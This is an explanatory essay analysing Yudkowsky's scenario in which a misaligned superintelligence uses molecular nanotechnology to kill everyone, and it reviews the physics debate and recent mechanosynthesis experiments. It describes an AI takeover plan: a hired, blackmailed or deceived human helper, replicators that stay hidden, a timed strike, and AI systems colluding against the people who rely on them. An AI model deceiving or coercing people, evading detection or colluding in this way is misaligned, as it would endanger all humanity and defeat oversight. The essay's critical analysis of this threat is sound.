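# Could a misaligned AI quickly cause a catastrophe with molecular nanotechnology, and would anyone be in its way?

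## What does the scenario claim, and what does it assume?

Molecular nanotechnology is proposed machinery that builds products by placing molecules or atoms in chosen positions, and can build copies of itself in the same way. Nobody has made it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has used it for nearly twenty years as his main illustration of how an AI system could kill everyone. In his best-known account, an AI far more capable than any human designs the machines, obtains the first parts from commercial laboratories, lets the machines multiply until they are everywhere, and uses them to attack everyone at the same moment. The account makes claims about chemistry and manufacturing. It also depends on assumptions about how fast this would happen and what everyone else would be doing meanwhile, which Yudkowsky explains less fully.

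### Basic terms

The word "nanotechnology" covers much more than molecular nanotechnology. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a review by a charity evaluator, distinguishes nanotechnology in general from both molecular nanotechnology and atomically precise manufacturing (roughly the same thing as "molecular manufacturing"). Treder and Phoenix make a similar distinction in *Small Machines, Big Choices*. They expect global catastrophic risks from machinery that builds products atom by atom, but not from most other technologies called nanotechnology.

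The proposal centres on mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules instead of letting them collide at random in a fluid. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the difference with LEGO in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ordinary chemistry is like shaking a bag of bricks and keeping whatever sticks together. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in living cells, do better by joining ready-made pieces in a set order. Mechanosynthesis would put each individual brick where the builder wants it.

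A nanofactory would use many such tools in parallel to build large products and other nanofactories. Since the tools do not exist, the first ones would have to come from bootstrapping, in which something cruder, such as designed proteins, builds a better generation of tools, which then builds a better one. The material at the end of the process is usually "diamondoid". Chemists use that word for a family of small cage-like hydrocarbons, while writers on molecular nanotechnology use it for any stiff, densely bonded solid similar to diamond.

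Self-replication would let a few microscopic machines affect the whole planet. If every machine copies itself each round, one machine becomes about a thousand after ten rounds and about a billion after thirty. Living things already multiply this way. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are solar-powered factories about a micron wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Doubling continues only while material and energy last and nothing eats the replicators, which is why algae have not covered the Earth.

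*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It need not be hostile to be dangerous, because a powerful system indifferent to people could still use up the matter they are made of. Yudkowsky (2006) warned in a draft chapter on AI and global risk that a system's ability to wipe out humanity does not show that it would do so, just as its ability to cure diseases does not show that it would cure them. He feared that a developer would wrongly believe a system was friendly.

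### How the scenario changed

Yudkowsky worried about a nanotechnology catastrophe before he wrote about an AI causing one. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he forecast in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would come between 2003 and 2015, and he put the chance of human extinction from it at 70% or more. "Grey goo" was the common name for a scenario in which self-replicating machines kill everyone on Earth. His remedy at the time was to build friendly AI as fast as possible. The catastrophe did not happen, and in his later writing the AI builds the replicators.

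The 2006 draft became Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the chapter's scenario, the AI learns to specify proteins that will fold into working parts it has designed. It orders the material from mail-order synthesis laboratories, some of which advertised a 72-hour turnaround at the time. A person whom the AI has paid, blackmailed or fooled receives the packages and mixes the contents. This produces a crude, wet system that follows outside instructions and builds a better system, and the process repeats until it reaches molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky put the time at "on the order of a week" from when the AI could solve the protein folding problem (working out what shape a chain of amino acids will take).

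In that version, the AI seeks what Yudkowsky calls "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on the physical world on a large scale and at its own speed. He argued that molecular nanotechnology qualifies because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of identical, precise parts. The AI could use it to rearrange the matter of the solar system, which would kill people without a coordinated strike because the new arrangement would not include them.

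The better-known version of the scenario appears in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a long list of reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be lethal. It keeps the mail order and the unwitting helper from the 2008 version but drops the one-week timeline without giving another. Yudkowsky also treats protein folding as no longer an obstacle. He writes that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve it, and that this objection became less common after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. His point is only partly fair, because AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a given protein sequence, whereas the 2008 plan had to solve the harder, reverse problem of finding a sequence that would do a chosen job inside a working machine.

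The ending was also new. The nanofactory now builds "diamondoid bacteria" that multiply using sunlight and carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They spread around the world on the jet stream, enter human bloodstreams and "strike on a timer". The term "diamondoid bacteria" seems to be Yudkowsky's own, from about 2021. He means replicators roughly the size of bacteria but made of a much stiffer material, and biologists would not class them as bacteria.

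In 2025 nanotechnology became peripheral to the scenario. The second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled "One Extinction Scenario" according to SuperSummary's guide, is about Sable, an AI trained by a company named Galvanic. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose a takeover in which the AI has no general ability to build things with atomic precision, and they hold that their wider argument does not depend on that ability. They put the technical case for nanotechnology in the online supplement. There, replicators double in number every hour and drift unseen through the open air until almost every person has probably inhaled at least one, and then they all release a toxin at once. In a second ending, close to the one from 2008, the machines kill people incidentally while harvesting the Earth's resources.

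### Five steps

The fullest version of the scenario, from 2022, has five steps. An AI designs the first molecular parts, somebody makes them, these crude parts build better machinery, the machinery copies itself and spreads, and finally it kills everyone at once. The 2008 version stops at the spread, while the 2025 supplement includes the killing in one of its two endings.

| Step | Yudkowsky, 2008 | *AGI Ruin*, 2022 | Online supplement, 2025 |
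|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The AI solves protein folding and specifies working parts | The same, with folding no longer an obstacle | Mostly a matter of thinking, with some experiment |
| First manufacture | Laboratories ship the material; a paid, blackmailed or fooled person mixes it | The same, with a bribed or persuaded person | Ribosomes make the first tools; the supplier is left open |
| Bootstrapping | A crude wet system builds a series of better ones | A first-stage nanofactory builds the final machinery | Proteins build smaller and more precise tools in stronger materials |
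| Replication and spread | Exponential growth of infrastructure | Growth on sunlight and air; spread by jet stream | Hourly doubling on sunlight and air; unseen spread |
| Simultaneous strike | None; people die as matter is rearranged | Timed, from inside the bloodstream | Timed release of a toxin, or death as a side effect |

A failure at any step stops the sequence, though an AI that failed might try again. Some steps are also harder than others. AI Impacts, a research group, objected to the image of everyone falling dead in the same second. It argued that an AI that did this to a society like the present one would probably doom itself too. People run the power stations, mines and chip plants that its hardware depends on. *AGI Ruin* allows for this, since Yudkowsky has the AI reach capabilities "independent of human infrastructure" first, and the replicators in the supplement can join together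 to build power plants. But meeting the objection this way makes the third and fourth steps harder. A weapon only has to spread and poison, whereas a system meant to outlive its victims needs machinery general enough to replace an industrial economy, either before the strike or very soon after.

### Days or months

The first of the scenario's two main assumptions is speed. In 2008 the stated timescale was "on the order of a week". In 2022 Yudkowsky claimed only that events do not by default unfold on a timescale "that makes it easy for us to react". In 2025 he and Soares wrote that they do not expect the phase of experiment and testing to be "all that long", and that a lead of "mere months" might be enough to destroy every competitor. An aside in the same passage hints at how long the spreading stage lasts, since the people who escape the toxin are those who have spent the past month in a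 submarine.

The short times depend on an estimate of how fast an AI would think. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagines a millionfold speedup, which by his estimate would fit some 19,500 years of thought into a week. The 2025 figure is a speedup of at least 10,000, derived in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the supplement. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, the transistors are still about 10,000 times faster. At that rate, a week holds roughly 190 years of thought, which is still a lot, though a hundredth of the 2008 figure. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the comparison as a point about what physics permits, not as a forecast of how many operations a simulated neuron would take.

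None of this makes a laboratory faster. If an order takes 72 hours to come back, a week has room for only two orders, one after the other. Engineers normally design, build, test and correct a new machine many times. The one-week timeline from 2008 therefore assumes that the AI gets a new kind of machine right on the first or second attempt. The supplement responds, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, that a very fast thinker could run many tests at once and untangle the muddled data afterwards, or could build devices that run experiments faster.

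### Nobody in the way

The second assumption, the no-intervention assumption, is that no other capable actor, human or AI, detects, blocks or outpaces the system while it carries out the steps. Yudkowsky does not list this as a premise, but the wording of each version implies it. In the 2008 version, an AI with nanotechnology could rewrite the solar system "unopposed". In the 2022 version, the helper "has no idea they're dealing with an AGI", and the replicators "hide" until the timer runs out. In the 2025 version, the replicators spread "invisibly".

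Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting no opposition have changed. In 2008 he relied on a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some key threshold of intelligence. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, and a mind that made one would have no rival of similar ability. By 2022 his argument included rivals. *AGI Ruin* describes five other actors able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can, and several times uses Facebook's AI laboratory as the example of a competitor that catches up within six months. Yudkowsky counts each competitor as one more chance for someone to build a lethal system, not as a defender.

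The 2025 book returns to a single AI, Sable. Its strength comes from a training method that nobody has used before, which makes it perform better the more machines it runs on, according to the book's text as quoted in AI in Context's comparison of the book with its own retelling. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this is partly realism. They give the examples of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full board without a handicap, and ChatGPT, each of which was basically alone in its class when it came out. They add that small differences can have large effects, as when a nuclear reaction that yields 0.98 neutrons per neutron dies away while one that yields 1.02 explodes. The analogy shows what a threshold would do, but separate evidence is needed on whether AI ability has such a threshold and whether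 the leader would cross it months before anyone else.

The two assumptions lean on each other, and a little notation makes it plain. Let *T* be the time from the moment an AI becomes capable of the plan until the strike, *L* its lead time (how many months it is ahead of its nearest rival), and *R* the time people would need to discover the plan and stop it. The scenario goes through without opposition if

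*T* < *L* and *T* < *R*.

Almost any lead is long enough if *T* is one week, but by Yudkowsky's own count, five other actors would have reached the same capability if *T* is two years. The plan would then work only if their systems failed to notice, stood aside or joined in. Joining in would be collusion, meaning cooperation between AI systems against the people who rely on them to check one another. A longer *T* also means more shipments, laboratory work and failed attempts for people to notice. Yudkowsky concedes this in the reverse case, where a friendly AI sends out nanomachines to destroy the world's AI chips. He writes that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at that "because people will notice".

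### What "lower bound" means

Yudkowsky calls the 2022 plan his "lower-bound model", meaning the least that a superintelligence could do, not a forecast of what one would do. The model combines a lower bound on the machines with a lower bound on the plan. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose 1992 book *Nanosystems* is the classic analysis of such machines, often chose parts that were easy to calculate over parts that would work best, so the technology's true limits should be higher than his figures. A superintelligence could also use a better plan, including one no human has thought of, so its best plan is at least as good as this one. In 2008 Yudkowsky made the same point about obstacles, arguing that an AI blocked on one path would take another.

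This logic protects his argument from one kind of refutation. Proving that diamondoid replicators cannot work would rule out only one route, without limiting what a superintelligence could do by others. But if the plan is infeasible, it no longer shows that a superintelligence could do at least that much, and the claim must then rest on some other plan or on a general belief that clever systems find a way.

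Drexler's cautious calculations concern the performance of finished machines. They don't set a minimum time for getting from a vial of proteins to the first such machine, so they can't show whether the week proposed in 2008 would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this. They write that a technology being possible in principle does not necessarily mean that early smarter-than-human systems could build it, and they call their view that a superintelligence could do so a "best guess".

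In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky used "conservative" in yet another sense. He recommended that AI designers assume a system can do anything, then ask whether it would still do no harm. This is sound practice, like building a bridge to hold heavier lorries than anyone expects. But the assumption is incautious for estimating how likely the catastrophe is, because it takes all five steps for granted.

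## Are such machines physically possible?

Every step of the scenario needs a machine that nobody has built. Scientists have argued for decades about whether it could exist, mostly in response to two books by Eric Drexler. *Engines of Creation* (1986), written for the general public, describes "assemblers", microscopic machines that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, including copies of themselves. It also describes an early version of Yudkowsky's replicators, a tough artificial "bacterium" that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. *Nanosystems* (1992) is more technical and was based on Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT. Drexler told GiveWell that *Engines of Creation* used a less conservative standard of proof than *Nanosystems*.

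### Stiff arms and thermal noise

Heat makes it hard to build with single molecules, because at room temperature they constantly jostle. Living cells use this motion, letting molecules drift until they bump into the right partner. In mechanosynthesis, a mechanical arm would instead carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and press it against the workpiece. The arm would have to hold its tip steady enough to reach the intended atom rather than its neighbor.

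Such an arm behaves like a spring. Its stiffness, *k*ₛ, is the force that it takes to push the tip aside by a given distance. Heat gives the spring an average energy of ½*kT*, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Setting this equal to the average energy stored in the spring, ½*k*ₛσ², gives the typical distance σ that the tip strays:

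σ = √(*kT* / *k*ₛ)

At room temperature *kT* is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ² is 4 × 10⁻²² square metres, so σ is 0.02 nanometres. Bonded carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart, so the tip would have to stray more than seven times its typical distance to reach a neighbouring atom. That would take about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 29 times *kT*. The odds fall exponentially with the energy required, so the tip is less than a trillionth as likely to be at the neighbouring atom as at its target. Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* uses the same formula and puts the precision of a rigid device working in a vacuum at about 0.1 nanometres, slightly less than the width of an atom.

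Ten newtons per metre is a modest requirement, since a single carbon-carbon bond has a stiffness of about 440 when stretched. Designers can also make a part more accurate by making it bigger. Merkle's *Reliability of nanocomputers* (1991) points out that a part twice as big is twice as stiff. In the formula, doubling the stiffness squares the already tiny odds of an error. An arm a hundred times softer would stray by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the length of a carbon-carbon bond, so it could not target one atom rather than its neighbour. This is a problem for bootstrapping, because the first tools would be soft. The early device Drexler proposed, a sort of 3D printer that works in liquid and builds with biological molecules, would be accurate only to about a nanometre.

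Drexler designed an arm to do the job. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Freitas and Merkle, it would be 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, with 49 parts not counting the base. Drexler calculated that it might make only one error in 10¹⁵ operations. His cruder "minimal assembler" would have about a hundred moving parts and 20 million atoms, and could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. If each atom takes one operation to place, each copy would have 0.2 errors on average, and about four copies in five would have none.

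The machines' speed comes from their small size. A part moving a millionth of the distance at the same speed can make the trip a million times as often. In Drexler's estimate for GiveWell, a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres a second, with molecules one nanometre apart, delivers 100 million molecules a second. He cut this by a factor of a hundred to be safe, leaving a million operations a second for each device. At a million atoms a second, one device would take more than a billion years to build a single gram, according to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. *Nanosystems* proposes building a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. If each device adds a million carbon atoms a second, that would take about five quadrillion devices working in parallel.

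These calculations use well-understood physics, and the one for the arm is easy to check, but it treats the arm as an isolated spring. In a working machine, the drive that moves the arm also vibrates, and friction between moving parts is always accompanied by random forces. Bigger parts reduce the resulting errors but use more power. The formula also gives only the position of the tip, not what happens chemically when the tip arrives. The best-known dispute about Drexler's work eventually came to focus on that chemistry.

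### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley was a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he wrote that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers", a phrase quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. He thought such fingers could not exist. They would be too fat, because they would be made of atoms themselves and several would not fit around a single reaction. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger firmly enough to travel with it may not detach at the destination.

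Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter, which *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented with three further letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position reactive molecules, not loose atoms, and the atoms in a molecule stay attached to their neighbours without being gripped individually. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers.

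Smalley replied that a machine using something like enzymes would need water, and could then make only what is stable in water. Living things cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or titanium. He also asked how the machine would get its enzymes and detect damaged ones. A machine that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Chemical groups fixed around the reaction site could do much of what a solvent does. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or choose a different product. He added that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without biology, for example by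 depositing them from a reactive gas.

In his last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but seldom the one you want. For the right reaction, he said, many atoms have to move in the right way at once, and a robot arm controls only a few directions of motion. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

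Smalley's objection about fingers failed. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with scanning probe microscopes (instruments that can push single atoms around with a fine tip), is sceptical of molecular manufacturing. Yet in a 2011 interview that GiveWell quotes, he said chemistry on single atoms by mechanical force alone is "demonstrably valid", and that Smalley had misunderstood key parts of it. Richard Jones, another sceptical physicist, did not think Smalley's case was as decisive as critics had hoped.

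The better objection is that the list of usable reactions is short. Answering it requires checking each reaction separately, first by quantum chemistry and then in a laboratory, and calculations about the stiffness of an arm can't replace those checks. Researchers have simulated tools for placing carbon on diamond, but a few simulated reactions do not show that a factory would work. However, a machine made mainly of carbon and hydrogen, as Drexler proposes, needs only enough reactions to make its own parts and some useful products. Moriarty called Drexler's choice of system in *Nanosystems* "careful and clever" because it took account of the main problems of surface science, but he doubted the claim that the method would extend to nearly everything else.

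### Heat, sticky surfaces and vacuum

In *Soft Machines* (2004), Jones doubts that engineers can scale down ordinary machinery in the way Drexler proposes. One reason is Brownian motion, the constant battering of any small object by the molecules around it. Another is the strength of surface forces. If you shrink a machine a thousandfold in length, its volume falls by a factor of a billion but its surface area by only a million. Forces between surfaces therefore become a thousand times more important relative to weight, and parts that would slide past each other at ordinary size may stick together. Jones expects these problems to be worst for devices that work in ordinary surroundings, and less serious in the extreme cold and near-perfect vacuum of a physics laboratory.

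In a 2008 essay, he pointed out that in very small spheres of diamond, the outer layer or two of atoms will rearrange itself into graphite, the soft form of carbon in pencils. A part with a surface like that would not keep its shape. Participants in *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, an online discussion of the essay, answered with adamantane, a ten-atom piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen atoms capping its surface. It can melt at 270°C and crystallise again without turning into graphite. Scanning probe microscopes also place their tips with atomic precision at room temperature, despite thermal noise. Both are good replies, but adamantane has no moving parts, and the microscope is a large laboratory instrument.

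Jones went too far in concluding that rigid nanomachines would have "virtually nil" economic importance if they worked only when cold and in a vacuum. Industry already runs expensive processes in vacuum chambers, and a nanomachine factory could do the same. The restriction is a much bigger problem for a replicator that floats in the open air. A machine a micron wide would have to let raw material in and keep everything else out, and any stray molecule that leaked through could react with its tools. Proponents recognize this difficulty too, and Freitas and Drexler both place their most delicate chemistry in a vacuum or some other inert space.

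None of this proves that such machines are impossible. Jones accepts that nanoscale machines can exist, because cells are full of them. He mainly doubts the move from soft machines to hard ones. He told GiveWell that nobody knows how to make this move, though he also could not rule it out on technical grounds. The scenario requires this move, because its first tools are made of protein and its last are made of diamondoid.

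### What the academies concluded

In 2006 the US National Academies published a review of molecular manufacturing that Congress had ordered. It took up four pages of a longer report on the national nanotechnology programme. The committee found no specific error in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as a forecast. It thought nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually achieve. It recommended funding experiments to connect the theory to something people could build.

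The committee compared Drexler's work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 worked out how rockets could explore space, and to modern studies of space elevators. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator. The comparison was balanced and didn't indicate whether molecular manufacturing is more like rockets or space elevators.

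Drexler reads the review as finding no fundamental problem. He told GiveWell that leaders of the field in Washington had pressed for a negative verdict, and that the recommendation to fund research disappeared from the executive summary. GiveWell's account of the text supports part of his reading. But "no error found" is a weak result when the review also says that the numbers cannot be relied on, because his case depends on those numbers, including error rate and speed.

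Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had been harsher in 2004. They reported that most scientists thought a mechanical self-replicating nanorobot impossible, and repeated Smalley's point about fingers. Their verdict deserves less weight than their standing suggests, because they spent only a few paragraphs on the question and the assembler they considered, which picks up single atoms and can make any object, is not what *Nanosystems* proposes.

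### The argument from biology

Yudkowsky and Soares point to algae to show that some such machines are possible. Algae copy themselves using sunlight and air, and their ribosomes build whatever protein their genetic instructions describe. Proteins can in turn build other materials, such as bone and wood. The laws of physics therefore allow a microscopic, solar-powered, programmable factory.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that living things are far from the best machines possible, because evolution is slow and has trouble with designs that need several changes at once. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that raises reproduction by 3 per cent, which is a large advantage, has a 94 per cent chance of dying out, and if it survives it takes on average 768 generations to spread to everyone. An engineer can design several parts together, but if an evolved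 improvement requires five genes, each present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 has all five. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of freely rotating wheels, which are very useful but which, by their count, evolved only three times, each time at the scale of molecules.

This is a good explanation of why nature might have missed some designs, but it does not show that any particular missing design works. Evolution may have produced no diamond machinery because it could not get there in small steps, or because such machinery is bad at the things cells do, and we can't tell which from its absence alone.

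Yudkowsky's main reason for preferring the first explanation is the strength of chemical bonds. He has often described proteins as held together by something like static cling, and contrasted them with machines that would use covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. This is misleading chemistry, because a protein is a long chain whose links are covalent. Mostly weaker forces keep the chain folded into its working shape, along with some covalent bridges between sulphur atoms. The supplement acknowledges the covalent chain in a footnote.

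Yudkowsky answers critics on this point by arguing that a structure fails at its weakest link, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. This is right about folded proteins, which lose their shape when heated even though their chains stay whole. It is less useful for explaining why living material in general is weak. Many weak bonds side by side can be stronger than one covalent bond, which is why a Kevlar fibre snaps before it slides out from between its neighbours. Yudkowsky also concedes that individual bonds in bone are about as strong as those in diamond. Bone breaks more easily largely because its structure is less regular.

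The more important reply is that a machine often needs weak bonds. A typical hydrogen bond, one of the forces that keep proteins folded, has an energy of about four times *kT* at room temperature, so heat can break it and let it form again. A covalent bond between carbon atoms takes more than a hundred times *kT* to break, so heat practically never breaks it. An enzyme uses weak bonds to take hold of a molecule, change shape around it and let it go. A tool that grips only with covalent bonds has to break them at every step, which is a stronger version of Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. Cells can also take a damaged protein apart and reuse the pieces, whereas a broken piece of diamond is very hard to recycle.

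Catalysts do not always need to be flexible. Some small ones are fairly rigid, and making a catalyst stiffer can improve it as long as the stiff parts do not get in the way of the reaction. So a hard machine with a few flexible tools may be possible. If it were made of diamond, it would be tough, but it might still be unable to do the chemistry needed to make another one.

### Would a working design turn into a cell?

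Some critics take this reasoning much further, arguing that anyone who designs a free-living replicator and fixes each problem in turn will end up with something like a living cell. A replicator must carry out many different reactions and keep them from interfering with each other, so it needs catalysts that recognise particular molecules and change shape, which in practice means enzymes. Enzymes need a liquid, and water is the best one available. They also need moderate temperatures, because the weak bonds that let them move will not hold at 200°C. Once the machine has enzymes, it needs something like a ribosome to make them, and a rigid robot arm would then be useful only for building more robot arms.

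Building with diamond makes the problem worse. Adding carbon to diamond at room temperature requires very reactive ingredients, which would destroy any enzyme they touched. The machine would therefore have to do this work in a high vacuum and maintain that vacuum while moving material in and out. It would also have to open its own shell to divide, but nothing can easily remove carbon from diamond at low temperature.

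Defenders of Drexler object that this argument ignores much of *Nanosystems*. If a machine holds molecules in exactly the right place, they say, it should not need a catalyst that recognises them. The critics answer that holding molecules in place brings them together, but they must still get over an energy barrier to react, and lowering that barrier is the main thing a catalyst does. Drexler proposes using ingredients so reactive that the barrier is small, or pushing them over it mechanically. That might work, but something has to make those ingredients, and a machine supplied only with air and sunlight would have to make them itself.

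The argument also depends on many steps. If there were ten, and each were 90 per cent likely to hold independently of the rest, the chance of all ten holding would be only about 35 per cent. Proving replicators impossible would require ruling out every design, whereas a single working design would prove them possible. But that design would have to meet every requirement in the same tiny package, so it would not be enough for one design to solve the problem of vacuum and another the problem of fuel.

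### Three different claims

People who argue about whether "nanotechnology" is possible often mean different things by it. The least ambitious claim, that someone could build a microscopic machine that beats bacteria in some respect, is very likely true. Biologists have already altered the genetic code of living cells, and an organism with a sufficiently different code would resist the viruses that infect its relatives. Freitas's design for an artificial red blood cell, discussed in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows how large a gain might be in a single respect. It is a diamond or corundum pressure vessel one micron wide that in theory would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Nobody has built it, and it is not designed to reproduce. Jones thinks artificial machines are unlikely to outperform organisms at the organisms' own tasks,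 which include surviving and multiplying outdoors.

A bigger claim is that a general-purpose nanofactory could build a wide range of large products from instructions. The specialists GiveWell interviewed generally found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle, though some doubted particular parts of it. Moriarty thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. His view may be compatible with Drexler's, since Drexler says he does not propose a machine that can make any possible object. GiveWell knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. Living cells are only limited evidence for a general-purpose nanofactory, since ribosomes are programmable but directly make only protein.

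A diamondoid nanofactory is possible only if further conditions hold. There must be enough reliable reactions to make every part, the surfaces must keep their shape, and soft tools must be able to build the first hard ones. Drexler's calculations make such a nanofactory a serious possibility, but they cannot establish it without experiments. Freitas and Merkle write in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that assembling molecular parts by positioning them is "still in its infancy".

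Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario needs a diamondoid nanofactory that is the size of a bacterium and can live outdoors. Drexler told Smalley that his nanofactories contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", and even his minimal assembler would float in a bath of ingredients prepared by ordinary chemists, each molecule with a handle for the machine to grip. Chris Phoenix, who believes that runaway replicators are physically possible, listed for GiveWell some of what one would need: a tiny mobile factory, an equally tiny plant for processing raw material, a computer to control it and a system for harvesting what it feeds on. *Nanosystems* supports parts of that list, mainly the factory and the computer. Yudkowsky has since said that he mostly prefers to speak of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" makes people object that nobody knows how to build a diamond lattice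 mechanically. The new term allows for other materials, but Drexler did many of his calculations for diamondoid.

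## How close is present technology?

Researchers are working towards molecular nanotechnology by two routes, which GiveWell calls "hard" and "soft". On the hard route, a microscope moves single atoms into place. On the soft route, biological molecules such as DNA and protein fold themselves into designed shapes. Drexler and Jones, who disagree about much else, both think the soft route is more promising, while Moriarty prefers the hard one. Yudkowsky's scenario needs both routes because it starts with protein and moves on to diamondoid.

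### The Nanofactory Collaboration

The longest attempt at the hard route began in 2000, when Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle were working at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. It grew into the Nanofactory Collaboration, which by 2010 had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries. Their plan called for four capabilities: building diamond by mechanosynthesis, assembling the parts under computer control, running millions of assembly lines in parallel, and designing the machines. They put most of their effort into mechanosynthesis.

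The basic operation was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Chemical bonds hold the pair to the tool, so the tool can't release it by opening a grip. The pair has to bond to the surface while still attached to the tool, and then its bonds to the tool have to break before its bonds to the surface do. In 2004 David Mann and colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, simulated a tool that held the pair between two germanium atoms, each set in a small diamond-like cage. Lowering the pair onto the surface released about 3 electronvolts of energy. (One electronvolt is about 40 times *kT* at room temperature.) Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply by pulling harder.

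But pulling harder does not determine which bonds break, and the atoms ended up in a lower-energy state if the tool took the carbon back with it. In the simulations, the germanium tool failed to leave its carbon behind in four runs out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. The researchers also found that two loaded tools would fuse if they met, and that one could strip hydrogen from another, disabling itself. A later paper used a more detailed simulation and claimed that the germanium tool placed its carbon every time. Only an experiment could show which simulation was right.

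Only one experimental team joined, led by Moriarty. In a 2004 debate, he had called this same reaction "practically near-impossible", partly because he could not see how one tiny tool would find another. But the Collaboration's proposals interested him enough to try, and in October 2008 he began five years of experiments with about $3 million in funding.

His team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poorly resolved images, mostly for practical reasons. A microscope tip constantly loses its atomic sharpness, and on silicon the operator can restore it by pushing it gently into the surface, which leaves a fresh silicon point. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon only needs heating to about 1,200°C. Without a clear image, nobody could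 have told whether a carbon pair had landed. The team moved to silicon and had much more success, including a switch they could flip by pushing with the tip, but they did not place carbon on diamond.

The Collaboration published little after the early 2010s, but some of its founders' work continued in private. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought a firm named Nanofactory Corporation in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, an announcement by a scientist at the company. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote some of its recent papers. The Canadian government has paid for part of the research.

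### Carbon on silicon, 2025 and 2026

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the tiny current that jumps the gap. Researchers have also used such tips to push atoms around since 1990, when two IBM scientists spelled their employer's name in xenon atoms. But the tip is a poor chemical tool because researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged, and the arrangement can change during the work.

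*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope that reverses the usual arrangement. The moving probe ends in a flat silicon crystal, and the sharp points are identical molecules scattered on the surface below. As the probe passes over one of these molecules, the molecule produces an image of the probe. The same molecule can then react with the probe, so the building happens on the end of the probe. When one molecule is used up, the operators move to another and continue at the same spot on the probe. This deals with Moriarty's worry about how to find one tool with another.

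The company designs these molecules and makes them by ordinary chemistry. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (Huff, Blue et al., 2025) describes an early type that stands on silicon and holds up a single carbon atom with two hydrogens. Most of the later work used a type with three legs, a rigid cage with a germanium atom at the top, and a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves the carbon highly reactive. The operators then turn the voltage off and bring the two sides together mechanically. In the first experiment, the tool pulled single hydrogen atoms off the probe.

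In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same tool to add carbon atoms in pairs. They first stripped two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to make a landing site, then brought a carbon pair towards it in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the pair's length, taking an image after each step. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also put a second pair on top of one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before.

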